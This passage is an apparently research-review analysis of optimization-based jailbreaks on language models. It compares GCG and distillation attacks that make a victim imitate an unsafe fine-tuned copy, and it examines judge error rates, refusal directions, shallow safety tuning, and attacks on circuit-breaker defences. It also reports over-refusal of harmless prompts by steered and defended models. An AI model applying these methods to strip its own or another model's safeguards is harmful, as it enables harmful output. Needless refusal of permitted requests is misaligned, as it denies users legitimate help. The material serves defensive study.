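The 40-point gap between GCG's 56% and FLRT's 96% is not a reliable measure of how much the new objective contributes. Thompson and Sklar's comparison uses the same victim for both attacks, but little else matches. Zou and colleagues had reported the 56% a year earlier, using a different search, a shorter attack text and a different way of judging answers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that reproduced 30 attacks in a common test setup, treats a success rate as the joint product of the requests, the victim, the judge and the test procedure, and warns against comparing rates unless all four match.

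Length and layout alone can have a large effect on the success rate. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2 with the standard opening as the target throughout. It succeeded 13% of the time with a 20-token suffix, 26% with a 40-token suffix, and 42% when GCG wrote the whole 40-token prompt, with no fixed request in front. On Llama-3, the same three setups gave 13%, 16% and 14%. Thompson and Sklar's comparison used Llama-2, where length and layout matter a great deal, and their search could both lengthen the text and place some of it before the request.

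The 13% is also a useful check on the older 56%, since both figures are for GCG with a standard opening on Llama-2-7B. Zhu and colleagues got the lower figure with a smaller selection of AdvBench requests and a stricter judge.

Another GCG result makes the gap look smaller. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on many requests at once, and it worked on 84% of new requests to Llama-2, as measured by matching stock phrases. Thompson and Sklar's equivalent prompt reached 90%.

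Some of the differences worked against the new method. Thompson and Sklar's objective penalized unreadable text, and they found that this penalty made attacks weaker. GCG had no such penalty. GPT-4o is also a stricter judge than phrase matching. The new method as a whole may therefore have improved on GCG by more than the published numbers suggest. The main results don't show how much of the improvement came from distillation, because they include no run that replaces output matching with prefix forcing and keeps everything else the same.

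### One prompt for many requests

Thompson and Sklar optimized a single prompt for three victim models at once, using ten training requests. On those ten, the prompt succeeded 90% of the time with Llama-2, 60% with Phi-3 and 100% with Vicuna, compared with 88% to 90% on new requests. A prompt would normally do better on the requests it was optimized for, and Thompson and Sklar suspect that the ten were harder than average by chance. With only ten requests, each one changes a model's success rate by ten percentage points.

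Of the models not used in the search, the prompt worked best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and worst on Llama-3-8B, where it succeeded 3% of the time. Llama-3-8B is still vulnerable to the method, since prompts optimized on it succeeded 93% of the time. This particular prompt exploited something that the three original victim models shared and Llama-3 lacked.

Weak transfer is common among optimized attacks. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested attack strings across 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Thompson and Sklar did not optimize a second prompt with a different objective, so we can't tell whether distillation helped or hurt transfer in their case.

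They did test which parts of the prompt mattered on Llama-2, by deleting pieces of it:

| Text kept around the request | Success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 90% |
| First two passages before the request, and the closing part | 76% |
| First passage before the request, and the closing part | 54% |
| Closing part only | 43% |
| Everything before the request, without the closing part | 1% |

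The text before the request more than doubled the success rate when the closing part was included, but had almost no effect without it. Most of that text was a long, rambling third passage, which added only 14 points. Thompson and Sklar could not explain its role.

The test is only limited evidence about layout because the search optimized all the pieces together. A closing part optimized to work alone might have done better than 43%. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the search, because every version came from the same run.

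### Changing one thing at a time

Two years later, Ben-Tov and Sharif ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the objective. They attacked Gemma-3-12B with a baseline that used MAC, one of the best search methods in their ranking, with prefix forcing and a 20-token suffix. They then tested eight changes that other researchers had proposed, applying each one alone.

For each variant, they optimized suffixes on 15 harmful requests separately, using three random starting points per request. They attached each of the 45 resulting suffixes to 100 other requests, scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a judge model that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores for each suffix. The table compares each variant's median suffix score with the baseline's.

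| Change to the baseline | Median score on new requests |
|---|---|
| Loss that requires each target token to beat all others by a margin | Slightly lower |
| Clamp from FLRT, which ignores further gains on tokens above 60% | Lower |
| Extra term that rewards attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Extra term that pushes activations away from the refusal direction | Slightly higher |
| Target taken from an unsafe copy's answer (teacher tokens) | More than 1.5 times as high |
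| Unsafe copy's output probabilities as the target (teacher probabilities) | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Search started from a handwritten jailbreak | More than twice as high, but very variable |
| Handwritten jailbreak template around the request | Highest, with every suffix above 60% |

Both variants with a teacher clearly beat the baseline. Four other variants kept the baseline's target and changed only the loss, and they gave no consistent gain. Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that the target itself, a standard agreeable opening, was limiting the attack.

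The refusal-direction result is weak evidence against the single-direction objectives that Cakar and colleagues tested, because Ben-Tov and Sharif added the refusal-direction term to prefix forcing and tried it at one setting on one model. Still, under equal conditions, a better target helped much more than pushing along the refusal direction.

Two controls replaced the optimized suffix with twenty exclamation marks. On their own, the exclamation marks scored 2%, so the victim model rarely answered these requests without an attack. Inside the handwritten template, they scored 72%. Optimizing the suffix raised that average by at most about 6 points, so the handwritten text accounts for most of the template's score. An unsafe teacher considerably improved the automated search, but the best results on this model still came from using the handwritten template.

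Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison with suffixes optimized on ten requests at once. Targets from the unsafe copy reached about 2.9 times the baseline's median. (Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the baseline's median was at most about 34%.) The clamp, which had lowered the score with one request, now raised it to about 1.5 times the baseline. A likely reason is that the clamp stops the search from further optimizing targets it has already reached, so it works on the others instead.

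The experiment measures how well a suffix transfers to new requests. Such transfer is the first benefit Thompson and Sklar claimed for distillation, and the results support that claim. However, their headline figures are for prompts used on the same request they were optimized for, where a teacher could matter more or less.

### The teacher's words or its probabilities

Both teacher variants use the same abliterated copy of Gemma to write the first 20 tokens of an answer. With teacher tokens, the search forces the victim to produce exactly that text, which is ordinary prefix forcing with a different target. Only the variant with teacher probabilities does output matching, because its search minimizes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions at each position.

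Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the gain from matching the unsafe copy's probabilities and the gain from matching its tokens each as more than 1.5 times the baseline, and they claim no advantage for probabilities. Their results are good evidence for letting an unsafe copy write the target, but they don't separately support matching the copy's full distribution, which is the part of the method properly called distillation.

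This fits the mathematics, since matching reduces to forcing when the teacher puts all its probability on one next token. If it puts nearly all its probability on one token at most of the 20 positions, the two searches receive almost the same guidance. This also fits Zhu and colleagues' success with selected openings, which used text from uncensored models but not the models' probabilities.

Part of the gain may also come from the target's length rather than its source. The baseline's targets were agreeable opening phrases that Claude wrote for each request. Twenty tokens of a real answer can run past the introduction and into the substance, which puts the victim model further into a compliant response. A baseline with equally long targets from another source would show how much of the gain comes from length.

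Thompson and Sklar force the opening and match probabilities only after it. This might also do better than the version in this experiment, which matches probabilities from the first token, but nobody has published that comparison.

### How far to trust the judges

All of these rates come from automated judges, which flag some harmless answers and miss some harmful ones. A judge's precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Low precision inflates a success rate, and low recall reduces it.

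Thompson and Sklar found GPT-4o more reliable than phrase matching but did not report its error rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test of similar judges on 100 answers to AdvBench requests. Three experts had labelled the answers, and about half were successful jailbreaks. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' majority label 88% of the time. The judge from the GCG paper counted 23% of the failures as successes. If it did so at the same rate elsewhere and missed no real successes, a true success rate of 79% would be measured as 84%, the figure Zou and colleagues reported for their universal suffix. This small correction favours Thompson and Sklar.

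But some chat models are poor judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges' verdicts on 596 answers with human labels. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three chat models prompted as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The measured success rate equals the true rate times recall divided by precision. If half the answers were harmful, then at these error rates the measured rate would be about 58% with the classifier, 35% to 40% with the chat model that had the highest recall, and 3% to 4% with the one that had the lowest.

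GPT-4o must have missed fewer harmful answers in Thompson and Sklar's test than a recall of 0.65 implies, because a judge with that recall and a precision of 0.81 could report a rate of at most about 80%, even if every answer were harmful. False positives are the greater risk for rates above 90%. Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. With the range of precision Gao found for chat models, Llama-2's 96% would become 78% to 90%. This correction is only a rough guide, because a judge's precision tends to be higher when most answers are harmful.

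The evidence on StrongREJECT, which Ben-Tov and Sharif used, looks more worrying at first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human ratings of 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, taken from five attacks on four open models. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, but the paper's percentages are the reverse, 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, since the paper also notes that answers became rarer as the harmfulness rating rose. If so, StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four-fifths of the answers it flagged.

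Those answers were unusually hard to judge. One of the attacks made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. The paper's main finding, that four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance, comes from the same pool, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. Ben-Tov and Sharif averaged the scores over all 100 requests instead of selecting high-scoring answers. Zhu and colleagues' 800 hand-labelled answers are closer to what Ben-Tov and Sharif scored, because GCG produced them without searching through thousands of samples. StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three existing judges Zhu and colleagues tested, although they had tuned its threshold on those same labels.

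Even when one judge scores every variant, the ranking can be wrong, because the judge's precision can differ between attacks. Suppose one attack has a measured success rate of 40% and half of its apparent successes are real, while another has a measured rate of 30% and nine-tenths are real. Their true rates are 20% and 27%, so the second attack is the stronger one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a real example, in which the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after correcting for precision.

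Judging errors could bias Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison in either direction. Zhu and colleagues found that judges overrate incomplete and unfaithful answers, which standard openings often produce. That would inflate the baseline's score and hide some of the teacher's benefit. But a victim model pushed to imitate the format of a harmful answer might produce convincing but useless steps, which would inflate the teacher variants' scores. Ben-Tov and Sharif have published the suffixes and the answers, so other researchers could settle this by labelling a sample by hand.

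### Larger models, reasoning models and activations

Both studies tested output matching only on small victim models. Thompson and Sklar's had at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests was Gemma-3-12B. Ben-Tov and Sharif included a 26-billion-parameter model when they ranked searches, but not when they compared objectives. A larger model might follow a teacher's answer more readily after starting it, or it might more reliably detect that the answer was becoming harmful and stop.

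None of the victims was a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. With such a model, the first 20 tokens of the teacher's output would usually be the start of that reasoning. A prompt could make the victim match those tokens perfectly, but the victim might still refuse after hundreds more tokens of reasoning. The experimenter could match the answer instead, but would have to hold the reasoning before it fixed, and the victim might never produce that reasoning on its own.

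No one has run a comparable test of activation matching. Ben-Tov and Sharif's refusal-direction term uses the victim's activations but does not compare them with a teacher's. The obvious experiment would keep their baseline and replace its loss with the squared distance between the victim's and teacher's residual streams. It would also need a new teacher, because Thompson and Sklar's version of activation matching requires one whose later layers are identical to the victim's, and abliteration usually edits weights throughout the model.

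## What the method shows about where safety tuning sits

When a prompt makes the victim behave like its unsafe copy, the victim's weights haven't changed, so it could already produce the answer unless the prompt contained it. Its refusal also depended on the input, because changing the input removed it. But the prompt's success doesn't show where in the model the refusal came from.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes. The training might make an early layer mark the word "pancake" as forbidden, make a late layer favour "Sorry" whenever cooking comes up, or change every layer slightly. A prompt could defeat any of these versions and produce the same recipe, so the recipe wouldn't show which layers the training had changed.

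Researchers have looked for safety tuning at particular token positions in an answer, in directions of activation space, and in particular layers and weights. A result about one of these doesn't settle the others. For example, safety tuning could change every layer but affect only the first word of an answer.

### The opening of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety tuning mostly changes how an answer begins. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has no safety tuning, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions, but to only 2% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model how text continues after an apology, so safety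 tuning only had to make the apology likely.

They then ran both versions on the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

Safety tuning that changes only how a model opens its answers can make the model look very safe. Suppose a base model opens compliantly 80% of the time and completes the harmful answer in 90% of those cases, so it gives the full answer 72% of the time. If safety tuning lowers the first rate to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the full answer only 0.09% of the time, but anyone who can supply the compliant opening still gets it 90% of the time.

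Llama-2 was slightly less extreme. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully 42% of the time. The rate rose to 52% with 10 tokens, 56% with 20 and 57% with 40. Some of the 43% of attacks that failed with 40 tokens probably produced incomplete or off-topic answers, like the ones Zhu and colleagues found. But Thompson and Sklar also saw Llama-2 agree to a request and then refuse it. Safety tuning may have its largest effect on the opening of an answer, but in this model it seems to affect later tokens too.

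Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn safe behavior beyond the first few words of an answer. People writing example refusals naturally refuse from the first word rather than starting to comply and then declining. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself, so once the model always opens with a refusal, training almost never penalizes what it would have written after a compliant opening.

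*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes a token's logit in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the model's own. If the target is 1 and the base model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 0.98, the gap is only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, the updates from later tokens shrink towards zero as the base model's probability for those tokens approaches 1. In the two Llama models they measured, this probability rose sharply after the opening of the refusal but levelled off at around 0.5, so the effect should weaken learning from later tokens without stopping it.

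They also found that inserting a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after a long safe beginning. So the opening may matter mainly because it usually sets the direction of the text, which later words can still change.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a supplied opening works by defeating a special safety mechanism. Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the opening. In a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with no safety tuning, this reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the rate at 64%. The result held in a 7-billion-parameter model. Since the opening had a similar effect on a model with no refusals to defeat, most of that effect seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently.

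How much safety tuning concentrates in the first tokens also depends on how developers train the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on 256 examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The difference from the base model then extended much further into the answer, and the attack success rate with 40 supplied tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training order that suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method.

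In models that reason before they answer, safety tuning can have its main effect later still. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation before making a decision. Its predictions differ most from those of an unaligned version around that decision, then converge with them. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) reports on a model trained to recover from bad reasoning. When the researchers gave it a flawed start, 69% of its first self-corrections came after the first quarter of the reasoning it then wrote. We therefore can't infer where a newer model's refusals begin from the results for Llama-2.

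### What this means for the distillation objective

Thompson and Sklar make a teacher by fine-tuning a model's safety away. Qi and colleagues also tracked this kind of fine-tuning, training Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two updates, 76% after four and 88% after six. They then measured the KL divergence from the fine-tuned copy to the original at each token of answers written by the copy. Again, it was largest at the start of the answers.

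This is the same quantity that output matching reduces, measured before the search has added any attack text. Most of the gap between teacher and victim is therefore probably in the opening tokens, where Thompson and Sklar use prefix forcing. Their distillation term covers the later tokens, where the two models already agree more closely.

This may help explain why Ben-Tov and Sharif saw no clear advantage from matching the unsafe copy's probabilities over forcing its words. The later tokens can still matter, especially for a victim like Llama-2 that can agree and then refuse, because even a small average divergence can hide a few positions where the victim might switch to a refusal. Thompson and Sklar trained their teachers on 2,500 examples, so those teachers may have differed more from the victims throughout the answer than this copy did after six updates.

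### A direction that controls refusal

Measurements of the output don't show what inside the model produces a refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in the residual stream. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the chat-format tokens that follow an instruction. For each layer and token position, they subtracted one average from the other:

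$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gave many candidate directions per model. They kept the one that best removed refusals when deleted and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour little.

To delete a direction, they subtracted from each activation $x$ the part that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. With two dimensions, suppose $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ is (5, 5). The component along $\hat r$ is 3 + 4 = 7, so the program subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat r$. It repeats this at every layer and every token.

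Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Deleting the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Some results don't fit well with the idea that refusal has a single switch, which the fine-tune removes and the jailbreak prompt turns off. With its refusal direction deleted, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers on a standard benchmark 80% of the time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and 23% of the time with its default one. For Llama-2-70B, the rates were 63% and 4%. For Qwen-7B, a model from Alibaba, the rate was between 75% and 79% either way. Llama-2's default instructions contain safety guidelines, but further tests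 suggested that their wording didn't fully explain the difference. Whatever the cause, Llama-2 could still avoid harmful answers without the refusal direction.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that refusal involves whole cones of directions. In the simplest cone, any mixture of two basic directions in positive proportions also controls refusal, so finding one direction that works doesn't rule out infinitely many others.

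*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) describes 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals, refusals because the model lacks an ability, and refusals because a request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and similar kinds had similar directions. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of internal features that all the kinds share, while other features affect the style of the refusal. This could explain why one direction has such broad effects even though refusal takes up more than one dimension.

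These results strengthen the case for matching whole activations rather than a single direction, but a close match wouldn't show which components of refusal mattered.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge they don't know what their direction represents. It might stand for the act of refusing or for something like "harm" or "danger". A jailbreak could keep the model from recognizing harm, or let it recognize harm without refusing.

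*Minionese* summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction itself and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. Changing one had different effects from changing the other, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Kwon found the same separation when supplying an agreeable opening to four small models. A linear classifier, or probe, scored the harmfulness of each request from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Requests that the models answered under this attack averaged 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as requests they refused without it. Kwon points out that this match is partly automatic, because the supplied opening comes after the prompt and a transformer can't revise activations at earlier positions. The scores still show that the models represented the harm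 strongly and complied anyway.

That representation still had some influence on refusal. With a weaker opening, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the harm score predicted which ones it would refuse somewhat better than chance. Adding the harm direction back into the activations during the answer restored refusal on 48% of requests, compared with 14% for a random direction of the same size. In another test, adding the harm direction over the first half of a short stretch of the answer worked as well as adding it throughout the stretch, while adding it over the second half had almost no effect.

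A distillation prompt could work differently, because it changes what the model reads before it answers. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. In Llama-2-7B, most jailbreaks looked harmless to these probes in the early layers. Some stayed that way in every layer, while others looked harmful in the last layers. The probes may have mistaken an unusual format for harmlessness, since they were trained only on plain requests. *JailbreakScope* also warns that a model need not use information just because a probe can find it.

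The harm signal may also be stronger than it appears at the answer's tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through an answer. Activations at these inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless text much better than activations at ordinary answer tokens did, and the separation improved as the answer went on. The victim could use such a signal to refuse late in an answer, though the signal's presence doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

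### Different attacks leave different traces

If all jailbreaks disabled the same mechanism, a probe trained on some of them should also work on the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods on five models. Their probes used the activations at the last prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Accuracy on attack methods in the probes' training data was at least 70% for every model and above 80% for three of them. Average accuracy on methods left out of that data was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

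This doesn't prove that each attack has its own mechanism. A probe can learn the surface features of successful role-play prompts and fail on suffixes, even if both kinds of attack suppress refusal in the same way. Kirch and colleagues therefore also used the probes to alter the models' activations. Non-linear probes, which can respond to combinations of features, changed compliance more strongly and reliably than linear ones, which suggests that no single direction accounts for everything that makes a prompt work.

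*CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the features in a small Gemma model that responded most strongly to harmful requests were not necessarily the ones that drove refusal. The largest difference between the teacher and the victim may likewise have little to do with refusal.

### Early layers, late layers and sparse weights

Thompson and Sklar made an unsafe teacher from a copy of Llama-2-7B by changing only the first four of its 32 layers. This seems to be a more direct clue, and it might suggest that safety tuning sits near the input.

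He and colleagues found the opposite in the same model. They measured how much each attention head and each MLP (the part of a layer that processes one token at a time) directly raised the scores of refusal words compared with agreeable words, and only a few components stood out. One attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing. Most of the important components were in layer 20 or later.

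These results are compatible because they measure different things. In a made-up example, layer 2 writes a 1 into the residual stream when a request is harmful, and layer 21 reads the 1 and adds 5 to the score of "Sorry". The method of He and colleagues would give layer 21 a contribution of 5 and layer 2 a contribution of 0, because layer 2 affects the score only through layer 21. But fine-tuning layer 2 to stop writing the 1 would remove the refusal.

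Two studies of model weights, both cited by Arditi and colleagues, suggest that refusal may depend on a small part of the model. Wei and colleagues (2024) removed selected neurons and low-rank parts of the weight matrices, which damaged the model's safety but left its useful abilities largely intact. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be less toxic, and could then undo the change by rescaling a few MLP weights. Both results support the view that tuning leaves a model's existing abilities in place and makes a small change that controls their use.

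However, a single direction in activation space can involve weights throughout the model. To delete their direction permanently, Arditi and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings and matrices in every layer.

### Why a successful edit doesn't show a location

In the made-up example, an experimenter could also stop the refusal by fine-tuning layer 3, which had played no part in it. If layer 3 learned to write −1 on harmful requests, it would cancel the 1 from layer 2, and layer 21 would read 0. The edit would work, but it would be wrong to conclude that the refusal had been stored in layer 3.

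The early-layer teacher's success shows that changing four early layers is enough to produce compliance, but not that safety tuning had changed those layers. Fine-tuning may have removed the model's original internal signal that a request is harmful, or it may have added new computation that cancels this signal before later layers can use it.

Hase and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that the layers where a causal test located a fact in a language model were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit. The place where information matters during normal operation need not be where an experimenter can most easily change the result.

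Removing weights, as Wei and colleagues did, avoids adding a new counteracting rule, but it still shows only that refusal depends on those weights. In the example, removing layer 21's contribution would stop the refusal even though layer 2 would still detect the harm.

In one experiment, Kwon supplied an agreeable opening to the model's answer, then replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation from harmful requests. The model refused every time, and it did the same with the average from harmless requests. The first result therefore doesn't show that the harmful state carried the refusal. Any large replacement interrupted the agreeable text, and the model then went back to refusing.

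A more convincing localization would show that a component responds to harmful requests, that removing it stops refusal, that restoring it brings refusal back, and that similar changes elsewhere have much less effect. The early-layer teacher provides none of this evidence because Thompson and Sklar chose the layers for a practical reason, to leave the layers above the comparison unchanged.

### Whether the prompt and the fine-tune work the same way

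A distillation prompt makes the victim imitate the teacher's answers, but the victim may not produce them the way the teacher does. Their computations must start differently, because the teacher has different weights and the victim reads extra text.

Attention is an obvious way for the extra text to act. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B with 128 harmful requests. The activation at the last prompt token pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the request had no suffix or a random one, but with the adversarial suffix it looked much as it did for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their focus from the request to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues support this account in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, where blocking much of the information from a GCG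 suffix stopped the attack.

The teacher has no suffix, so it can't ignore a request by attending to one. But both routes could lead to the same later state, in which the components that produce refusals receive no signal of harm. Work by Ball and colleagues (2024) gives this idea some support. According to Thompson and Sklar, it found that different types of jailbreak activate some of the same internal directions. According to He and colleagues, it found that jailbreaks move activations from a harmful region towards a safer one.

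He and colleagues' own measurements look less uniform. The table shows the average activity of the two most important attention heads in Llama-2-7B. They scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its usual level on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and on plain harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
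| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |

In measurements by He and colleagues, only DeepInception, a template-based attack, made both the refusal head and the agreement head behave much as they do on harmless requests. GCG and PAIR (the latter uses a language model to rewrite the request) turned on the agreement head but left the refusal head fully active. GPTFuzz did nearly the reverse. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head.

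The GCG result also differs from what Arditi and colleagues saw on Qwen, where the suffix suppressed the heads that write the refusal direction. This suggests that even two suffix attacks may work differently. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, suffixes and measurements all differ.

There is also evidence that a prompt can bring a model closer to the internal state an edit produces without causing the same behaviour. Cakar and colleagues optimized suffixes against the refusal direction, but these rarely led to harmful answers, whereas deleting the direction often did, though their searches were short. Conversely, Mishra and colleagues' prompts with many examples of compliance worked even as the activations moved further from those of a steered model.

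The evidence suggests that the prompts and the unsafe fine-tuning first change the model's computation at different points, but leaves open whether the computation later converges. That may depend on the objective used to select the prompts. Activation matching selects prompts that make the victim resemble the teacher at layer 20, so the victim should be more likely to share the teacher's later computation. Output matching selects prompts that produce similar words, regardless of how the victim computes them.

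### An experiment that could decide it

The early-layer teacher is well suited to a direct test because its layers 5 to 32 are identical to the victim's. An experimenter could copy an activation from one model to the other, and the same weights would process it.

The test would need harmful requests that the victim normally refuses but answers when given a distillation prompt, and that the teacher answers without one. The experimenter would record the victim's activations as it refuses each plain request. They would then copy these activations, one layer or attention head at a time, into the prompted victim and the teacher at matching points near the start of the answer, and let both models continue. If the prompt and the fine-tune work through the same later mechanism, the same replacements should restore refusal in both.

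A second intervention would block attention to the attack text, layer by layer. This can't affect the teacher, so it would show at which layers the attack text has its effect and whether they come before the components the two models share.

Kwon's result shows why the controls matter. The experimenter should make the same replacements with activations from harmless requests and with random changes of equal size. If these also restore refusal, the test has only disrupted the answer. Comparing successful prompts with prompts from the same search that failed to jailbreak the victim would help separate the causes of success from the general effects of strange text. The experimenter would also need to judge whether the answers were harmful, because Cakar and colleagues' suffixes changed the wording much more than the content.

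The prompts should come from prefix forcing and output matching as well as activation matching, because a similarity at layer 20 might otherwise exist only because the search selected for it. It would also be useful to fine-tune teachers from different random starting points, since two copies could learn to comply in different ways.

If restoring the same few heads brought back refusal in both the prompted victim and the teacher, while the controls did not, the prompt and the fine-tune would have disabled the same mechanism. The prompt would have done so through attention, and the fine-tune through changed weights. If the heads that restored refusal in the teacher had no effect on the prompted victim, the prompt would have produced the same kind of answer in a different way.

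## What the method means for defences and robustness tests

Safety tuning mostly changes how an answer begins, so a prompt that gets the model to start a harmful answer often gets it to finish. One remedy is to train on the activations that lead to harmful text, wherever in the answer they occur. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a defence of this kind in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Thompson and Sklar attacked it with activation matching days after the code and models came out.

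### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on two sets of text. The first contains harmful answers, with the requests removed so that the model's existing refusals don't prevent the harmful activations. The second contains ordinary conversations, some refusals, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

On the harmful text, the loss at a chosen layer is

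$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big),$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's activation and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation on the same text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, −3), the loss is zero. The later layers then no longer receive the signal they used to turn into a harmful answer, and the text tends to break down. On the second set, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations, which keeps ordinary behaviour in place. Training begins with all the weight on the harmful set and ends with the two sets weighted equally.

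Circuit breakers do nearly the reverse of activation matching. They change the model's weights to push its activations away from those that lead to harmful answers, while activation matching changes the prompt to pull the activations towards those of a model that complies.

In the reported results, average harmful compliance across nine attacks and a test with no attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the success rate of supplying the opening of the answer fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on a test of conversational ability barely changed. On WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

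### The July 2024 test and the replies

The post by mikes reports that activation matching easily broke the defended model, even when the search also had to produce readable text. It also reports that an ordinary prefix-forcing attack could work if it aimed for a different opening from the usual one, and calls this a moderate vulnerability. In the same post, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. The FLRT paper says only that the defended model had not proved robust in "initial experiments".

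Among several objections to the post, one reader asked why the OR-Bench and WildChat results differed so much. Confirm Labs then also ran five models on 200 harmless WildChat prompts. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
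| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On ordinary chat prompts from WildChat, the defended model refused less than half as often as Claude 3 Opus. It refused seven more of the 200 prompts than plain Llama-3 did, a difference that could be partly chance. But many of the WildChat refusals had nothing to do with danger. Claude, for example, declined to write fiction about copyrighted characters. OR-Bench isolates the borderline cases, and the defended model refused those far more often than the other models did. It refused to help somebody with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law", apparently because of that phrase.

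The borderline cases matter for judging the defence because the easiest way to make a model refuse more attacks is to make it refuse more of everything that looks like one. Some of the improvement against attacks may have come from this broader refusal. It can't explain all of the improvement, because the defended model still answered most of the OR-Bench prompts, and another reader noted that it correctly refused harmful requests that contained no alarming words.

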